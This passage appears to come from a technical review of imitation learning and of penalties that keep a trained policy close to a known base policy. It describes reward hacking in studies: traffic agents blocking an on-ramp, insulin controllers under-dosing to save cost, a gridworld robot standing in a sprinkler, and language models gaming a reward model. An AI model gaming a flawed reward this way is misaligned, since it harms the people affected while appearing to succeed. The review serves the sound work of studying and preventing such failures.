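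In ObjectGoal navigation, the student has to find an object of a given type, such as a baseball bat. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR had 22.7% success, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning alone. After full training, ADVISOR had 29.9% and reinforcement learning alone had 31.6%. The 1.7-point difference may be due to chance, and ADVISOR still scored slightly higher on the path-weighted measure, but there is no sign of a lasting gain in success. This is probably because most of the task is searching, and a teacher that walks straight to the object never demonstrates a search.

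### When the hidden information matters for safety

Like the value filter for robot arms, ADVISOR can stop imitation in the very cases where the teacher meets a requirement that the reward omits. Suppose a navigation program swings wide at a corner whenever someone is standing on the other side, which happens one time in ten. The student's camera cannot see around the corner, and the reward measures only speed and arrival.

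A plain clone would swing wide at a random tenth of such corners, which would protect hardly anyone. ADVISOR would do worse because, with $\alpha = 4$, its imitation weight is 0.66 when the teacher cuts the corner and 0.0001 when it swings wide, so training almost ignores the precaution. Weihs and colleagues recognise that states the student cannot tell apart may get different weights, and they propose averaging the distance over those states. That would give both cases a weight of 0.27, so training would still depend mostly on a reward that favours cutting the corner.

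This student should slow down at every blind corner. Neither the program nor the reward includes this behaviour, but a person steering the robot through its camera would probably slow down. So when the teacher is meant to supply a requirement that the reward lacks, a teacher who sees only what the student sees can be a better choice than one who sees more.

An adaptive imitation weight can also respond to the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) trained a driving student with a teacher that saw every nearby vehicle. The student's own observations had noise and random gaps. Several networks predicted the student's next observation, and the imitation weight rose when they disagreed. With half the vehicles hidden at each step, the weight fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 steps. Hidden vehicles appeared as zeros in both the inputs and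 the targets, so the networks easily agreed about them.

The average return over three runs was 89.2 with this adaptive weight, 105.6 with a fixed weight of 0.1 and 116.5 with a linear decay. Individual runs with the fixed weight ranged from 75 to 131, so its rank is uncertain, but the adaptive weight clearly did not justify its extra computation. Haklidir proposes predicting the full state instead but has not tested this. ADVISOR's distance should be less prone to this fault, because a hidden car that changes the teacher's action also makes that action harder to predict.

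### Training the teacher to be copied

ADVISOR leaves the teacher as it is. If the teacher is itself a trained policy, engineers can instead change what it learns. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train teacher and student together and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward:

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}\right)$$

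The teacher therefore receives less reward when it enters states where the student cannot match its actions. Another term in the teacher's loss moves its action probabilities towards the student's. Rendering the student's camera images at every step would be slow, so another network estimates the student's actions from the teacher's observations.

In one demonstration, a path through lava led to the goal, but the student could not distinguish the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher took the path, and students cloned from it failed. The penalised teacher walked around the lava, and its student reached the goal in every test. In simulated drone flight, the penalised teacher learned to point the camera where it was flying, which kept obstacles in view. Its student succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 5% for a clone of an ordinary teacher.

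The method also makes the teacher and student share their final layer, and a version with the shared layer but an unadapted teacher achieved most of that improvement, reaching 38%. The further 8 points from adapting the teacher are uncertain, because each method had only three training runs and the standard deviation was as high as 11 points. The evidence for adapting the teacher is stronger in a task where a robot arm opens a drawer. There, it raised success from 61% to 88%, and the adapted teacher kept the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

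The penalty creates a trade-off between doing the task well and being easy to copy. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) avoids this trade-off by restricting what the teacher can see. One encoder turns the teacher's observation into a vector, and another does the same for the student's. Training makes the two vectors similar when they describe the same moment and dissimilar otherwise. Information that only the teacher has cannot help match the student's vector, so the teacher's encoder tends to drop it. The teacher then learns its policy by PPO from these vectors alone, and the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

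The method depends on keeping the two kinds of training separate, so PPO may not change the encoders. When the researchers removed this restriction, the teacher still succeeded almost every time, but the student's success in a task with a hidden target corner fell from 100% to 28%. PPO had evidently taught the encoder to pass on the target. With the restriction in place, a separate network could guess the target from the teacher's vector only 25.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance.

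The table compares students on four tasks. In Corners, only the teacher is given the target corner. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, while the student sees only the three in front. In CollectHealth, the teacher is given the locations of the boxes, while the student has a camera. In QuarterCheetah, which uses a simulated running robot, the student sees masked images. The first three rows give success rates and the last gives returns.

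| Task | Clone | DAgger | PPO with imitation term | Penalised teacher | PPO alone | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| QuarterCheetah | −268 | −484 | −308 | 721 | 1,824 | 2,510 |

PPO alone solved the two grid tasks completely, but adding a term for agreement with a teacher that sees everything reduced its success to 28% on one task and zero on the other. When Mammadov and colleagues gave students the same information as their teachers, all the imitation methods matched or approached the teacher, so the missing information caused the failures. CollectHealth is an exception, because DAgger did slightly better there than PPO alone even with an unadapted teacher. The comparison does not include ADVISOR.

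*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method, which also reached 100% in TunnelVision and 98% in CollectHealth. The plain clone in that paper scored 47% in CollectHealth, compared with 28% in the table, so the figures for the weaker methods depend on details of the set-up.

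A teacher can be made easier to copy without using any information about the student. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained students to control simulated walking robots using only the last few camera images. Copying a teacher that saw the full state competed well with reinforcement learning when movements had predictable effects, but less well as the researchers added noise to the motors. Students sometimes did better when they copied teachers trained with extra motor noise than when they copied teachers trained for the actual conditions. The results fit the idea that training with noise produces a smoother policy, so that a small error about the state causes only a small error in the action.

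All three approaches require a teacher that engineers can retrain, which excludes most of the expert controllers that make imitation attractive. Engineers cannot retrain an archive of human driving, for example. Like the network-defence teacher, a retrained teacher also has no way to learn requirements that the reward omits.

### Giving the student a memory of its own attempts

Another approach keeps an all-seeing teacher but changes what the student knows when it copies. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the student first makes its own attempts, then sees what the teacher does in the same situation. It learns to predict the teacher's actions from the record of those attempts.

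Suppose a reward lies behind one of three doors and stays there over several episodes. A plain clone picks at random every time and needs three attempts on average. In the new method, the first student also picks at random, but a teacher's demonstration follows each attempt. The teacher opens the same door after a success and one of the other two after a failure. The second student learns this pattern. A third student, trained on the second student's longer records, learns to go to the last door after two failures. This reduces the average to two attempts, even though the teacher never searches.

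Policy averaging still applies here, but it now helps the student. The student averages the teacher's actions over the states that fit its record, and each failed attempt rules out some of those states. The resulting behaviour approximates posterior sampling, a standard exploration strategy that picks a possibility in proportion to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Under the paper's assumptions, the student's deviation from that strategy grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For a student trained on prepared records, it can grow with the square of that number, much like compounding error in ordinary cloning.

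When the hidden state changes within an episode, as in a maze, the student acts for a while, then the teacher takes over from wherever the student has ended up. On robot tasks with limited sensing, the method needed about 100 times fewer steps than approaches based on reinforcement learning. In about 78% of attempts, a student with only a wrist camera found a peg and inserted it. On a real arm with its cameras off, Poddar and colleagues report a 40% improvement over a clone in picking up a cube, based on ten trials. Their comparison methods include ADVISOR, and the new method beat all those tested on grid-world search tasks.

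The student can still take only actions that the teacher would take in some state. This works if the student can find the answer by trying those actions one by one without losing much. In Poisoned Doors the good door changes every episode, so past attempts reveal nothing about it, and the student would keep gambling because the teacher never opens door 1. In the dark mazes, the teacher's labels would never include the light switch. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training an additional policy on top of the student for actions the teacher never takes. They also warn that the student's exploration may be unsafe and recommend explicit constraints, which someone would have to write down.

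## Insulin, traffic and epidemic control: staying close to a known policy when the reward is wrong

In the navigation experiments, as in most of the others so far, researchers judged the student by the same reward it trained on. Such experiments cannot show whether imitation protects against a wrong reward. A direct test would train the student on one reward and judge it by another that it never sees. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran this test in five environments, including simulations of highway traffic, epidemic control and insulin dosing. In each one, they took a policy that already did the task acceptably, trained a student on a flawed reward, and compared several penalties for departing from the known policy.

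### Defining a proxy and reward hacking

The earlier definition of reward hacking doesn't specify the baseline for doing "worse" on the true reward, or what counts as a proxy. For example, an agent trained on the negated true reward would do terribly on the true reward, but nobody would call the negated reward a reasonable proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues settle both points by referring to the known policy, which they call the *base policy*. It has the same role as the anchor policy in the driving studies. They write the return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$ as an average over its occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

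$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

A reward $\tilde R$ is then a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions of the base policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

The $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the base policy ($J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$).

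The definition does not limit how far the two rewards may differ in situations the base policy never enters. This is realistic, because people who write a reward usually have ordinary behaviour in mind. The definition also makes the threshold for hacking depend on the base policy, so if the base policy is poor, a mediocre learned policy may not count as hacking.

### Three cloned controllers and two other base policies

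The traffic, epidemic and insulin base policies were all clones. For traffic, the researchers cloned the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following rule that also controlled the reactive traffic in the driving tests. They cloned the rule instead of using it directly because they wanted to reproduce the common case in which a base policy comes from imitation. For insulin, they cloned a PID controller with settings from the simulator's original designers. For epidemic control, they cloned several strategies, some written by hand and some used by governments during the COVID-19 pandemic.

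The other two base policies did not come from controllers. One was a language model trained to imitate example responses. The other was a robot in a small gridworld, trained on the true reward, and the researchers then made 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement. The gridworld experiment therefore tests the penalties but not cloning.

In the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks, each student's network started as a copy of the base policy, so training without a penalty amounts to cloning followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

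### How the students exploited the rewards

The traffic, epidemic and glucose tests come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In the traffic task, automated cars share a highway and its on-ramp with simulated human drivers. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter, while the proxy is higher when average speed is higher. In normal traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But the student learned to stop an automated car permanently on the on-ramp, so that highway traffic did not have to slow down for merging vehicles.

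Suppose 36 cars on the highway travel at 15 metres per second and four on the ramp at 10, for an average of 14.5. If the ramp cars stop and the highway cars speed up to 18, the average rises to 16.2, even though the four ramp drivers never arrive. In the 2022 experiments, the larger networks were the ones that blocked the ramp, so a reward that seems safe with a weak student may fail with a more capable one.

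In the epidemic task, the student sets the level of lockdown from test results, and the proxy omits the political damage its decisions cause. In the glucose task, the true reward measures a diabetic patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The student saved money by giving too little insulin. The reward in the original glucose test had the opposite fault, since it covered health but ignored cost.

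The gridworld robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. The language model was trained on scores from a small reward model, while the "true" reward came from a much larger one.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose training settings in which reward hacking would occur if no penalty were applied. The experiments therefore compare remedies and do not measure how common reward hacking is.

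### Penalising actions or occupancy

An *action-level penalty* compares the student's action probabilities with the base policy's in each state the student visits. An *occupancy-level penalty* compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. The researchers tried each penalty with the KL divergence and with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large departures more heavily. The table gives the median true reward of five runs, at whichever penalty weight produced the highest true reward.

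| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, action-level chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, occupancy-level KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, occupancy-level chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
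| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Starting from a clone gave no protection when fine-tuning was done without a penalty. The true reward became about 25 times worse than the base policy's in traffic and eight times worse in glucose control.

Action-level penalties prevented these disasters in every environment. In traffic, they also allowed a large improvement, about 70% of what training on the true reward achieved. In epidemic and glucose control, however, the student performed about as well after training as before, so the engineer could have skipped reinforcement learning and used the clone.

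With the occupancy-level chi-squared penalty, the student achieved 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in epidemic control. Penalising the distribution of states alone worked better for the epidemic, where the best result was −10.24, but in traffic the chi-squared version of that penalty hardly improved on the base policy. Good epidemic policies may be very different from anything the base policy does. If so, no penalty of this kind would let the student find them.

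In glucose control, whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered far more than which divergence it used. Moving the KL penalty from actions to occupancy gained 24.5 thousand points, and replacing KL with chi-squared gained another 1.3 thousand.

These action-level KL penalties are measured from the student to the base policy, so a large reward advantage overrides them faster than it overrides cross-entropy on a teacher's labels. An ordinary imitation loss could therefore do better or worse than the table suggests.

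### Choosing the weight without the true reward

The table overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to pick each weight. An engineer with a wrong reward cannot do that, and the results depend heavily on the weight. In traffic, an action-level KL weight of 0.0001 gave −45.72 thousand, while 0.00025 gave −1.33 thousand. In glucose control, none of the 14 weights for that penalty had a median above the base policy's.

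Occupancy-level penalties were also unsafe at some weights. The best chi-squared weight for glucose was 0.01. The true reward was −164.0 thousand at a weight of 0.0005 and −113.3 thousand at 0.05, so even a penalty that is too strong can leave the student worse than the base policy.

In traffic, glucose control and the gridworld, an occupancy-level chi-squared penalty worked best at a weight of 0.2 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. An engineer can measure that standard deviation without knowing the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the best weight was 0.02 times the standard deviation, and at 0.2 times the student barely improved on the base policy. Three simulations are a small sample, but 0.2 times the standard deviation seems a sensible starting weight.

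### How small changes in action add up

Suppose the base policy gives slightly too little insulin in half of its steps and slightly too much in the other half, at random. The student gives too little in 55% of steps. The action-level penalty sees a divergence of

$$0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.5} + 0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.5} \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

per step, which is tiny. After $n$ steps, though, the student has under-dosed $0.05n$ more times than the base policy on average. The base policy's own count varies with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt n$, so the shift is $0.1\sqrt n$ standard deviations. With a step every five minutes, that is 1.7 standard deviations after a day (288 steps) and 5.4 after ten days (2,880 steps). By then the student's patient has had a total dose that the base policy would almost never give, although no single decision looks unusual.

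The calculation ignores feedback. A real controller gives more insulin as glucose rises, which would offset some of the drift, at least while the clone still copies its teacher well. But Laidlaw and colleagues show the same pattern in simulated patients. A student whose dosing probabilities were close to the base policy's produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that action-level penalties cannot guarantee protection in general. Their example has a good state and a bad state, and a policy that leaves the good state cannot return. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state, but two further states, where the proxy and true rewards agree, make the overall correlation positive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with probability 0.01 per step and the student with probability 0.02. The divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step,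 yet the student's discounted time in the good state is about a third lower than the base policy's. As the discount factor approaches 1, the leaving probabilities and the divergence shrink towards zero, but the student still loses about a third of that time.

For any penalty weight fixed in advance, there is therefore some task in which reward hacking still raises the penalised objective. Within a given task, some weights may still work, as many did in traffic. The same construction works for the divergence from base policy to student, so a soft-label imitation loss on the student's own states has the same weakness.

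Occupancy avoids the problem because a policy's return is an average of the reward over its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward, including one nobody has written down.

### A bound on the true reward

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues turns this idea into a guarantee. Let $g$ be the student's gain over the base policy in true reward and $\tilde g$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

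$$g \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

The subtracted term grows with the student's departure from the base policy, measured by

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the student has raised the proxy by half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 0.5, the true reward has risen by at least 0.21 standard deviations. If the student had to move much further for the same gain, so that $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.41, so the true reward may have fallen.

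A weaker proxy allows a smaller guaranteed gain for the same departure, although the division by $r$ seems to imply the opposite. The bound can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, a factor that is 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

For training, the theorem suggests maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

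A better proxy allows a weaker penalty. A weight of 0.2 standard deviations, the best value in three of the four environments, would correspond to a correlation of 0.98.

The theorem requires that the student never take an action in a state where the base policy would never take it. A clone with a softmax output formally meets this condition, because it gives every action some probability. But if that probability is one in a million, a student that often takes the action has an enormous $\chi^2$, and the bound becomes useless. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which a better policy uses only states and actions that the base policy also uses, yet the bound never rises above zero.

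In practice, $r$ is also hard to calculate because it depends on the true reward. The designers might estimate $r$ by having experts rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

The ratio inside $\chi^2$ also makes it stricter than the KL divergence. If the student reaches a state and action 100 times as often as the base policy does, that pair contributes 99 to the average in $\chi^2$, but only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to the average in KL.

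### The cost of estimating occupancy

The two networks output action probabilities directly, but how often a policy visits every traffic situation cannot be listed. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) therefore uses a discriminator like the one in adversarial imitation. Each round, it runs the student and the base policy, trains the discriminator to tell their states and actions apart, and uses its output as an estimate of $\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}})$. It then subtracts the resulting penalty from the proxy reward and updates the student with PPO.

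The chi-squared version takes the exponential of the discriminator's output, so training crashed with numerical errors when the penalty had no cap. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found a more serious fault. When they ran the original code, the discriminator's loss in traffic stayed at about 1.4. A discriminator that gives even odds to every example has a loss of 2 ln 2, or 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing. Much longer training in each round brought the loss below 0.2, but raised the total training time from 5 to 10 hours for traffic, from 14 to 19 for the epidemic and from 7 to 37 for glucose.

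### Why the distinction disappears for single-turn language models

Developers of language models routinely use an action-level KL penalty when they train on human preferences, and it works reasonably well there. In the usual set-up, the model gets a prompt, writes one response and receives one score. The response has no influence on which prompt comes next, so the student and the base policy face the same distribution of states $\mu_0(s)$. The occupancy ratio is then

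$$\frac{\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu_0(s)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)} = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)}$$

and the two kinds of penalty are the same for any divergence of this family.

If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate action, the state is the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the probability of reaching a state is the product of the action probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The KL penalties are still equal up to a constant factor, but the proof does not cover other divergences. The equivalence fails once a user or a software tool replies, because the student's words then affect the input it receives next.

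In the language-model test, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The gap between the penalties is small, but the chi-squared runs were more consistent. A separate model used as a judge preferred the responses of one student trained with KL to the base policy's only 12% of the time.

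### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO trusts one proxy and limits how far the student can follow it. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the student to do as well as possible on the worst of them. If all rewards are standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, that worst reward gives the student an expected value of

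$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}$$

This max-min objective is close to ORPO's, and because it is the exact worst case, it is at least as tight as the earlier bound. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and a $\chi^2$ of 0.5, it guarantees a gain of 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 under the earlier bound.

A linear version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. It searches only for the worst weights, from which the designer can see where the proxy is most vulnerable.

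On the worst-case measure, the max-min students did far better than ORPO in most environments. In traffic, the max-min student scored −268 and ORPO scored −19,600. But the base policy scores exactly 0 on this measure, so training made the max-min student worse by its own objective. Evidently, either training did not come close to the optimum or a few rarely visited states dominated the estimate.

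The true rewards are more informative about ordinary use. In the next table, "ORPO, longer" is ORPO with the better-trained discriminator. The evaluation differs from the original study's, most visibly in traffic, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

| Environment | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
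| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

Neither method is clearly better. ORPO did best in traffic, the gridworld and the language-model task, while the linear version did best in the epidemic task. In that task, ORPO with its original discriminator got a lower true reward than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under the formal definition. Training the discriminator for longer fixed this but lowered the true reward in traffic and the gridworld.

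The max-min method still needs a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues chose it by worst-case score, which avoids using the true reward, and they suggest starting with a moderate value. In traffic, the student beat the base policy's true reward at $r$ = 0.3 and 0.4 but not at six other values between 0.1 and 0.8. ORPO, with the corresponding weights, beat it at six of those eight values. In the gridworld, the comparison favoured max-min because ORPO's true reward stayed below 1 at every weight from 0.021 to 0.05. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported true rewards of about 8 to 8.6 for ORPO at similar weights, and neither paper explains the difference.

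### A requirement hidden inside a total score

In the epidemic task, the true reward is the proxy reward minus a political cost. The base policy averaged −12.01 on both rewards, so the cloned strategies incurred practically no political cost, even though the proxy did not penalise it.

The max-min student and the ORPO student with the better discriminator kept the political cost at zero. The original ORPO student had a proxy score of −10.61 and a true score of −12.84, so its political cost was 2.23. The linear max-min student had the highest political cost, 3.97, but also the highest true reward, because it did so well on the other terms.

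That student is the best choice if the political cost can be weighed against other considerations, but the worst if it is a limit the government must not exceed. Engineers cannot tell these cases apart from a total score, so those who use a penalty to preserve a particular requirement should measure that requirement separately. The linear version has a related limitation, because somebody must list the features that might matter. Its worst-case score in the epidemic fell from 0.65 to −0.17 when the test added the political cost to the listed features.

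### Screening experience without a base policy

All of these penalties protect the student but also limit its improvement, since a student tied to a mediocre policy cannot move far from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method that needs no base policy. The student first learns to estimate rewards and returns from experience that contains no hacking. When a later reward differs from the student's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the student, one with the new experience and one without. It simulates both copies and scores them with the student's current estimates, then discards the new experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

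In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, students trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The robot tasks needed only random behaviour as the initial data, but for the gridworlds the researchers had to build a version of each task with no opportunity for hacking. The checks also need extra training and a simulator or a learned model of the environment.

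The method suits hacks that produce surprising rewards, such as a bonus from a faulty sensor. It is less clear that the method would catch the blocked on-ramp, where the speed measurements are accurate but leave out the waiting drivers. If the initial experience contains no information about their delay, the student may estimate that blocking the ramp is an improvement. A penalty for departing from normal driving would still discourage it.

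## Clones that have seen too little

The penalties for traffic, epidemics and insulin relied on clones that already did their tasks acceptably. A clone trained on a few recordings may be a much worse guide for the student. In unfamiliar states, it may give almost all its probability to an action that nobody demonstrated, and the penalty then pushes the student towards that action. This mainly harms learning from a correct reward. The clone may instead spread its probability widely, which is appropriate in unfamiliar states, but the penalty then hardly restrains the student. This is most dangerous when the reward is wrong.

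### Certainty where there is no data

Clones for continuous control often output a bell curve over actions, with a mean $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$ that both depend on the state. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) maps the variance of such a clone for a simulated robot hand that opens a door. The variance was small near the demonstrations, as it should be, but further away, where it should have been large, it fell almost to zero and kept falling as training continued. The training loss doesn't prevent this because it scores the clone only on recorded states.

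If the student's bell curve has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its divergence from the clone is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{clone}) = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

If the policy's mean and the clone's mean differ by 0.1, the difference adds 0.5 nats to the penalty when the clone's variance is 0.01, and 50 nats when it is 0.0001. The penalty's gradient with respect to an action $a$ contains the term $(a-\mu_0)/\sigma_0^2$. For an action 0.1 from the clone's mean, the same drop in variance raises this term from 10 to 1,000. The penalty therefore pulls the policy toward the clone's mean most strongly in unfamiliar states, where that mean is least reliable.

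To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues gave the clone a fixed mean that achieved 60% of the best performance on simulated walking robots, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and the students' returns collapsed or stayed low. Even smaller variances made the computation overflow.

Several simple repairs did not work. A minimum variance stops the numbers from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the student towards bad actions in unfamiliar states. An entropy bonus during cloning raised the variance in scattered patches and left it generally higher near the data than away from it. With a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the gradient grows with $1/\sigma_0$ instead of $1/\sigma_0^2$, but students anchored to it learned nothing useful on two robot-hand tasks. Combining several networks, as Huang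 and colleagues did for driving, prevented the collapse in only some regions.

### Clones that become less certain away from the data

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, which predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar states. Where no recorded state is similar, the prediction returns to a default mean with a wide variance. If that variance is 1, a difference of 0.1 between the student's and teacher's means adds only 0.005 nats to the KL divergence, so the student can explore freely in unfamiliar states while staying close to the teacher in familiar ones.

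On the door task, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success, the student reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps. AWAC, a leading earlier method, needed about four times as many. In another test on the same task, all the anchors had the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time when used alone. Students never got above 20% when the anchor's variance came from neural networks, including ensembles, but reached nearly 100% when it came from the Gaussian process. So an anchor that could usually open the door still stopped the student from learning to do so when its uncertainty was wrong.

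The advantage was smaller on a simulated running robot. With 15 demonstrations, the Gaussian process did best, but ensembles were competitive. With one demonstration, the gap widened because the Gaussian process did as well as it had with 15. However, it trains more slowly. An epoch took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 instead of 12 with 15,000.

A neural network can approximate the same behaviour. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, used a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, so that the clone returns to a near-uniform distribution away from its data. They then derived a reward from the clone:

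$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{uniform}}(a\mid s)}$$

In familiar states this reward is positive for the teacher's actions and negative for others. In unfamiliar states it is close to zero, so the student gains by returning to states the teacher visited. An overconfident clone would instead produce large rewards for arbitrary actions in unfamiliar states.

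In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used an improved version to fine-tune pi-0.5, a vision-language-action model. Success on a simulated threading task rose from 14% to 92%. Across six tasks, the improved version was the only method tested that never fell below the original model's performance, although it made little progress on a long assembly task. A real robot learned to push a cube along a track almost perfectly in about 28 minutes of practice. Scherer and colleagues warn that the method becomes less efficient when there are too few demonstrations to train a good clone, and that it reinforces the demonstrators' bad habits, such as hesitation.

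None of these experiments tested a wrong reward. The Gaussian process helped because it let the student depart from the clone in unfamiliar states, where the reward was a better guide. If the reward omits a requirement, the student can violate that requirement in those states.

### The price of an action the teacher never takes

Suppose the teacher never takes a certain action, but the clone gives it a probability of 0.001. A student that takes it once, with certainty, pays

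$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{clone}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.001} = 6.9 \text{ nats}$$

With an imitation weight of 0.1, this subtracts 0.69 from the student's objective, so the action is worthwhile if it raises the return by more than that. The penalty is the same whether the action is harmless or disastrous.

The penalty for actions the teacher never took grows slowly with more data. In the five-level heater example, suppose the clone counts the teacher's choices and starts from a uniform prior. After 500 identical choices in one state, each unused level has a probability of 1/505 and a penalty of 6.2 nats. After 5,000, the penalty is 8.5 nats. The wider spread that Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend for exploration lowers the penalty further.

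Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that cloning controls the wrong divergence. Training makes KL(teacher‖clone) small, and it can be as low as 0.001 nats in the example. A student identical to the clone has a KL(student‖clone) of zero but an infinite KL(student‖teacher), because it sometimes does something the teacher never does.

### Why more data may not close the gap

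Their main theorem concerns an ideal clone that uses Solomonoff induction. This method considers every program that could have produced the teacher's actions, gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, and updates the weights as data arrive. The student predicts the consequences of its actions with the same kind of ideal model. Its penalty is the total KL(student‖clone) over all its remaining actions. The theorem also assumes that something happens for the first time, and the result is strongest when that event is simple to describe. For the heater, the event might be the outdoor temperature falling below −15 °C. The proof then runs as follows:

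1. Take any program that could describe the teacher. Write a variant that behaves identically until the event, and from then on pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The variant needs some number $k$ of extra bits to specify the event, the reward and the target return, plus a fixed amount for the search. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-k}$ times the original's.
3. Because the event has never happened before, both programs predicted every recorded action equally well. No amount of data from before the event can change the ratio of their weights.
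4. This holds for every program, so after the event the clone gives reward-seeking behaviour at least $2^{-k}$ of its total probability.
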